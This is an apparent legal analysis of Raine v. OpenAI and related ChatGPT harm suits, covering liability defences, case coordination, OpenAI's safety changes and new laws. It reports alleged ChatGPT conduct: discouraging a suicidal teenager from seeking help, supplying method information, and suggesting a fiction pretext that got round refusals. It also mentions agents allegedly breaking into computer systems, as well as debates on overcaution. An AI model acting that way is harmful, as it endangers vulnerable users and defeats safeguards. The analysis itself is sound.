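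The parents can also propose a better alternative, in which ChatGPT refuses every question about methods, keeps talking, and alerts someone. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes safety notifications for parents of teenagers and a way for users to choose someone to receive alerts. Some teenagers will stop confiding in a chatbot that might tell their parents, and some have good reason to fear what their parents would do. But alerts don't require ChatGPT to end the conversation. California bars evidence of later safety improvements as proof of negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability. A jury could therefore hear about OpenAI's new features as evidence that a safer design was feasible.

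When Adam proposed leaving evidence of his plan for someone to find, ChatGPT argued against leaving it. Ending the chat or urging him to tell someone would have prevented that reply, and the second seems the safer design.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI's answer contains a general denial, which in California disputes every allegation at once. Its defences include lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, according to a Particle.news summary, *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The arguments that a chatbot is not a product and that its output is protected speech are best developed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, although OpenAI has also made the speech argument in the Tumbler Ridge suits.

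Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The ruling resolved no factual disputes and does not bind a California court. Conway later refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

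The product argument goes back to *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them much as they use instruments, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

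Character Technologies argued that product liability law does not cover services, such as its app, or intangible ideas. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app itself, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it, as the lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. For comparison, a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, while a Connecticut court had refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as one because the alleged harm came from its expressive ideas.

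Conway's distinction would help the Raines with some of their allegations. A memory switched on by default, the lack of an age check and the failure to alert anyone are features of the app. The offer to help write a letter looks more like content. The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because training shapes what it writes, and sycophancy is both a design flaw and a way of phrasing answers. If a California court rejected the product theory altogether, the parents would lose the first two counts and the favourable burden of proof, but they would keep the negligence counts, which do not depend on calling ChatGPT a product.

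### Is its output protected speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from damages suits as well as from censorship. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit over the suicide of a 19-year-old who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that the lyrics were protected because they were neither intended nor likely to bring about an imminent suicide. The court also read section 401 of the Penal Code to require intentional, direct participation in a suicide, which is a further problem for the Raines' unfair competition count.

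Character Technologies compared *Garcia* to earlier failed suits over music, films, television and video games. Conway answered that the defendants "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Futurism reported. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. A defendant therefore need not persuade a court that software is a speaker. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) overstates the ruling in reporting that she rejected the First Amendment argument.

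The Raines would do better to distinguish *McCollum* than to argue that ChatGPT's words are not speech. Osbourne recorded a song for the public years before the death and knew nothing about the listener who died, whereas ChatGPT was answering one boy about his own plan on the night he carried it out.

Some of the parents' allegations are safer from a free-speech defence than others. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the case of a man who had urged people in online chats to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, including through words that enable a person to do it. The ruling does not bind California courts, but if one took the same approach, the information ChatGPT allegedly supplied would be easier to sue over than its admiring comments on the plan.

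### Did someone else provide the content?

OpenAI raised Section 230, the 1996 US statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. A defendant using it must show that it provides an interactive computer service and that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* explains. It must also show that someone else provided the information. The statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and GPT-4o composed the replies to Adam.

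A company could argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to what the user typed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, answers that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across before, and people are still liable for what they say. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it does not protect chatbots. But Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts will keep extending the protection as far as they can, and that some have excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral".

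Courts have so far distinguished between AI that processes other people's content and AI that helps write it. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a website keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* notes that the same court has been less willing to protect AI that enhances or revises advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, it rejected the Section 230 defence in March 2026 because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. The plaintiffs still lost on a point of securities law, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

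ChatGPT's replies are a clearer case than the ads because OpenAI's model generated all of the text. This defence is probably OpenAI's weakest.

### Causation and duty

OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused Adam's death is a stronger defence. In negligence cases, courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant's carelessness left the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. Evidence that Adam planned his death over several weeks would help OpenAI under that rule.

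The rule for intended harm is different. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a man's family said the defendants had threatened and humiliated him until he took his own life. A California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

*Tate* may explain why the amended complaint emphasizes OpenAI's deliberate changes to its rules so heavily. But deciding to keep users talking is not the same as intending to distress them, and the lawyers added no claim for an intentional wrong. Conway's dismissal of a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress in *Garcia* may have discouraged them from adding one. The new allegations are more immediately useful for the punitive damages claim, which the parents can support by proving "conscious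 disregard" for users' safety.

The parents can also rely on the ordinary negligence rule that an intervening act does not usually excuse a defendant when the risk of that act is what made the conduct careless. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users because some of them might die, so it would be hard for the company to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. The parents would still have to prove that ChatGPT's replies were a substantial factor in their son's suicide.

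Negligence also requires a duty of care. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. It said that foreseeing the danger was not enough to create that duty, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering counsel. OpenAI could make the same argument about a general-purpose chatbot, and the 377 flagged messages would not by themselves defeat it.

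*Nally* helps OpenAI less against the allegation that ChatGPT made things worse. The pastors were accused mainly of failing to get the young man to a psychiatrist, whereas the Raines say ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and discouraged him from seeking help at home. A company that makes a product also owes its users a duty that a pastor does not. OpenAI has a stronger version of the argument in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, because the victims there were strangers to it, while Adam was its customer. In that suit, OpenAI says it had no duty to warn and could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

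Lawyers in a later San Francisco case have tried to avoid this problem with a claim that the Raines have not pleaded. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a count of negligent undertaking, which rests on the principle that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with care. On that theory, OpenAI's decision to build crisis safeguards could itself create a duty to make them work.

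### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by Futurism. The company says he broke its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

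In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. To show that OpenAI could have, the family's lawyers quote Altman acknowledging that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI's rule forbidding suicidal people to discuss suicide also shows that it expected some of them to try. Adam Raine's claim to be writing fiction is better evidence for the company, although ChatGPT had suggested that excuse.

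The terms of use are an even weaker complete defence. A minor in California can generally cancel a contract, and if he dies, his heirs can cancel it. The Raines' claim for their own loss does not depend on the terms, because they never agreed to them.

OpenAI could more realistically limit what it pays by arguing comparative fault. California juries divide responsibility by percentage in both negligence and strict liability cases, and they judge a minor against a reasonably careful person of the same age. If a jury valued the loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to Adam, the award would fall to $7 million. OpenAI's evidence about other websites, the fictional character and the people he tried to tell could therefore reduce the damages even if it didn't defeat the claims.

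## What has followed from the case

### One judge for all the ChatGPT cases

The judge who will rule on these defences is also managing many other families' suits. On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from adults who said ChatGPT had made them delusional. Eight days later the same lawyers petitioned for one judge to handle all seven together with *Raine*. By then the Tech Justice Law Project no longer represented the Raines.

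OpenAI supported the petition, but the Raines and First County Bank, both clients of Edelson PC, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, and San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists twelve cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports thirteen, probably because the lawyers' list included a suit that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

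Coordination puts suits from different counties before one judge, who decides shared questions once and organises the exchange of evidence. Each family can still have its own trial. In ordering coordination, Murphy decided only how to manage the cases, though National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the order as a sign that such cases have "graduated" to large-scale product litigation.

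Edelson PC stood to lose the most control in a coordinated proceeding, where a few lead lawyers usually question the company's witnesses and argue the common motions for all the plaintiffs. A firm outside that group has less say over its own client's case. The Raines also had the oldest suit and an unusually detailed record of a 16-year-old's chats, while most of the other plaintiffs' cases concerned adults. Their lawyers may have feared that weaker cases would affect the rulings in theirs.

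In the order, Murphy also paused every case until a trial judge took over, and barred challenges to the pleadings and motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, so its support for the petition was unsurprising. The petitioners argued that nothing would be lost because discovery had not begun in any of the cases. That is hard to reconcile with *Raine*, where OpenAI had been demanding documents from the family since September.

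Besides delay, OpenAI had a good reason to want the cases handled together. The petitioners expected the first eight cases to require testimony from at least 20 company employees, and calling the same 20 people in eight separate suits would mean 160 depositions. The disadvantage for OpenAI is that one unfavorable ruling, for example on free speech, would now affect every case.

The petitioners told the San Francisco Superior Court that mass injury cases almost always settle only after being grouped, though they admitted that the prospects here were hard to assess. A company will pay more to settle all the cases than to settle one. Such a settlement suits a family that mainly wants compensation better than one that wants a public trial or court orders, as the Raines say they do.

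Precedent favoured the petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court approved of coordinating about 600 breast implant suits that involved different makers and designs. The ChatGPT cases involved one company and, according to the petition, one model.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In July 2026 plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Schulman then appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and said he would change the team if its members could not cooperate (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). One of the co-leads is Rachel Lanier, whose firm counts 19 coordinated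 suits (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, undated).

The number of cases is still rising. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), as the group now calls itself, announced more suits, which it expects to be added to the proceeding. One is over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father, who lives in Lebanon, spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December. As of early December 2026, there is no known trial date or ruling on whether the coordinated claims are legally sound.

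### The memorial list

OpenAI's early demands for evidence caused the most bitter public argument in *Raine*. The company asked the family for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial services, footage of the services, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Jay Edelson called the requests "despicable".

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to look for witnesses. It says other causes explain the death, and friends, teachers or coaches may know about them. The parents' claim for lost companionship also makes their relationship with their son relevant. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of his friends, teachers and doctors. A list of mourners adds distant relatives and neighbours who know nothing useful, and families considering their own suit may decide they could not bear the same treatment.

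A California judge can limit demands that are harassing or unduly burdensome. No ruling on this demand is known. Murphy's order stopped both sides from filing motions about it but required them to keep negotiating over unresolved requests.

### What OpenAI changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and make emergency services easier to reach, Bloomberg Law reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set quiet hours, switch off memory, and receive an alert if human reviewers think the teenager is in acute distress. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to distress and began sending some sensitive conversations to slower models that reason before they answer. In January 2026 it started estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details,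 and on 13 February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The Raines ask for more than this in the *First Amended Complaint*.

| Order the Raines seek | What OpenAI has done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every user's age | Estimates age; adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age | A check on everyone |
| Require parental consent and offer controls | Offers controls | Consent; the controls work only if parent and teenager link accounts |
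| Tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts linked parents to acute distress | Alerts for other families, and for less acute cases |
| Refuse questions about suicide methods in a way users cannot get around | Trained newer models to refuse more reliably, with stricter rules for teenagers | A guarantee, which training alone cannot give |
| End such conversations automatically | Keeps the conversation going and points to help | The order itself |
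| Submit to quarterly independent audits | Publishes its own test results | An outside monitor with a court's authority |

The alerts are the change most likely to have helped Adam, whose parents did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. The alerts would have worked only if he and his parents had linked their accounts.

OpenAI's test results are encouraging, although the company selected the cases and wrote the rules the model was tested against. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians reviewing difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm had found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test on conversations chosen for their difficulty, the updated model followed OpenAI's rules 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the GPT-5 released in August.

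The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got a worse result in the same month when it gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts about self-harm and similar dangers. It judged 53 percent of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 43 percent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the interface for outside developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had tested before the October update. The parental controls were also easy to bypass. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, did so in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account.

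These tests measure answers and settings, but they don't show whether fewer people come to harm. Showing that would require comparing similar groups of users with and without the new protections.

It is also hard to say how much of this the Raines' suit caused. OpenAI had announced work on detecting distress on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the suit. It had also removed GPT-4o on 7 August, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying customers after they complained. When it retired the model for good, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits may have made that decision easier, but OpenAI had other reasons.

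The rules for teenagers are better evidence of the suit's influence. On 16 September, hours before Adam's father testified in the Senate, Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with under-18s, even in creative writing. That covers the workaround Adam had used, saying he was asking for a character. But by then the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring, had written to the company about deaths linked to chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry. The suit may have influenced OpenAI partly through those officials. OpenAI's internal emails could show which pressure mattered most.

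### The cases around it

*Raine* was the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Some accounts call it the first against an AI company, but Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies ten months earlier, in October 2024. The petition for coordination describes her suit as the first of its kind in the country.

Garcia's case ended without a trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The settlements left the Raines with no verdict to cite and no jury award to use as a guide.

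OpenAI has had less success in keeping related disputes in one court. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate sued it in federal court on 29 December 2025, about three weeks after Edelson PC had sued in state court for the estate of the mother he killed. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the state one to go ahead. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed on 13 April 2026. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one.

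He did not decide whether OpenAI is liable. But two judges may now reach different conclusions about the same chats, and the federal judge may rule first.

State governments have also sued. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite suicides, violence, delusions and bad medical advice, and they also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

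With that approach, a state generally avoids the Raines' hardest problem, which is proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The state must still show that OpenAI's safety claims to consumers were misleading, so what the company knew about failures in long conversations could matter as much in these suits as in *Raine*.

Advocacy groups are trying to bring cases without an injured user as plaintiff. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four organisations, asks a San Francisco court for orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, mainly over AI agents that allegedly broke into other people's computer systems. It relies on the same statute as the Raines' unfair competition count. Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property, which is difficult for a campaign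 group to show. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023 by accepting that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the practice it is challenging.

### Testimony and legislation

Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 that ChatGPT had begun as his son's homework helper and ended as a "suicide coach". He asked OpenAI to guarantee that the product was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Megan Garcia testified at the same hearing.

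Two weeks later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Future plaintiffs would then avoid one of the main legal uncertainties the Raines face. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to waive that liability. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

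California moved faster. Its governor signed two bills on 13 October 2025, and both took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law exempts only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Adam's use went far beyond those, which would weaken any argument by OpenAI that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a general assistant.

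People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Like the Illinois law behind the Facebook settlement, it may therefore attract class actions, here over missing reminders and protocols, as well as suits over deaths. It came too late for the Raines because California statutes do not normally apply to earlier events.

AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. OpenAI is relying mostly on those arguments, so AB 316 would do little to weaken its defence.

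### Do lawsuits make AI safer?

A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and make its managers testify under oath. OpenAI chose what to say about the problem with long conversations in its August 2025 post, but in discovery the Raines can ask when its staff first noticed the problem and what a fix would have cost. Legislators rarely know enough to write that kind of detail into a statute. The prospect of paying damages also gives the company a reason to find the cheapest effective safeguard itself.

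Jane Doe, the Edelson client who says her former partner used ChatGPT to stalk her, sued in April 2026. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Courts can occasionally act this fast, but this order preserved a suspension already in place. Requiring OpenAI to redesign a product used by hundreds of millions of people would be a much bigger step.

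Winning damages takes years. The closest comparison is California's coordinated suits over social media and young people's mental health. They had been running for about three years when a judge sent three of them to bellwether trials, which test how juries respond. Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that the first was due to begin on 27 January 2026. One plaintiff has since won $6 million from Meta and YouTube, by the Lanier Law Firm's account. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in far less time than those suits have taken, so a verdict about its design may arrive when few people remember using it.

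The results are also uneven. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' claims against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Lawyers paid from winnings prefer a case about a death with a saved chat log to one about a mild harm spread over a million users, even if the mild harm does more damage in total. When a case settles privately, as Garcia's did, other companies and the public may never see the evidence.

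The objection I take most seriously concerns overcaution.

Lawsuits can make a company pay for conversations that end badly, but it receives nothing for those that keep someone alive. The cheapest legal protection may therefore be to give a helpline number and end the conversation, even if that leaves some users worse off. Lawsuits over childhood vaccines created a similar problem in the 1980s, when they drove several American manufacturers out of the market and Congress set up a no-fault compensation fund in 1986 to keep the rest.

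Product liability law gives companies some reason not to cut off suicidal users, because a jury weighing a design's risks must also consider its benefits. ChatGPT still talks with suicidal adults, but OpenAI has been much stricter with teenagers. A 17-year-old can no longer get its help with a story about a friend's suicide, though that is a legitimate use, and a suicidal teenager may find it less responsive. Whether these limits protect teenagers depends largely on where they turn instead. Some will talk to a parent, but others will try a chatbot with weaker rules, and OpenAI says Adam had already consulted at least one other AI service.
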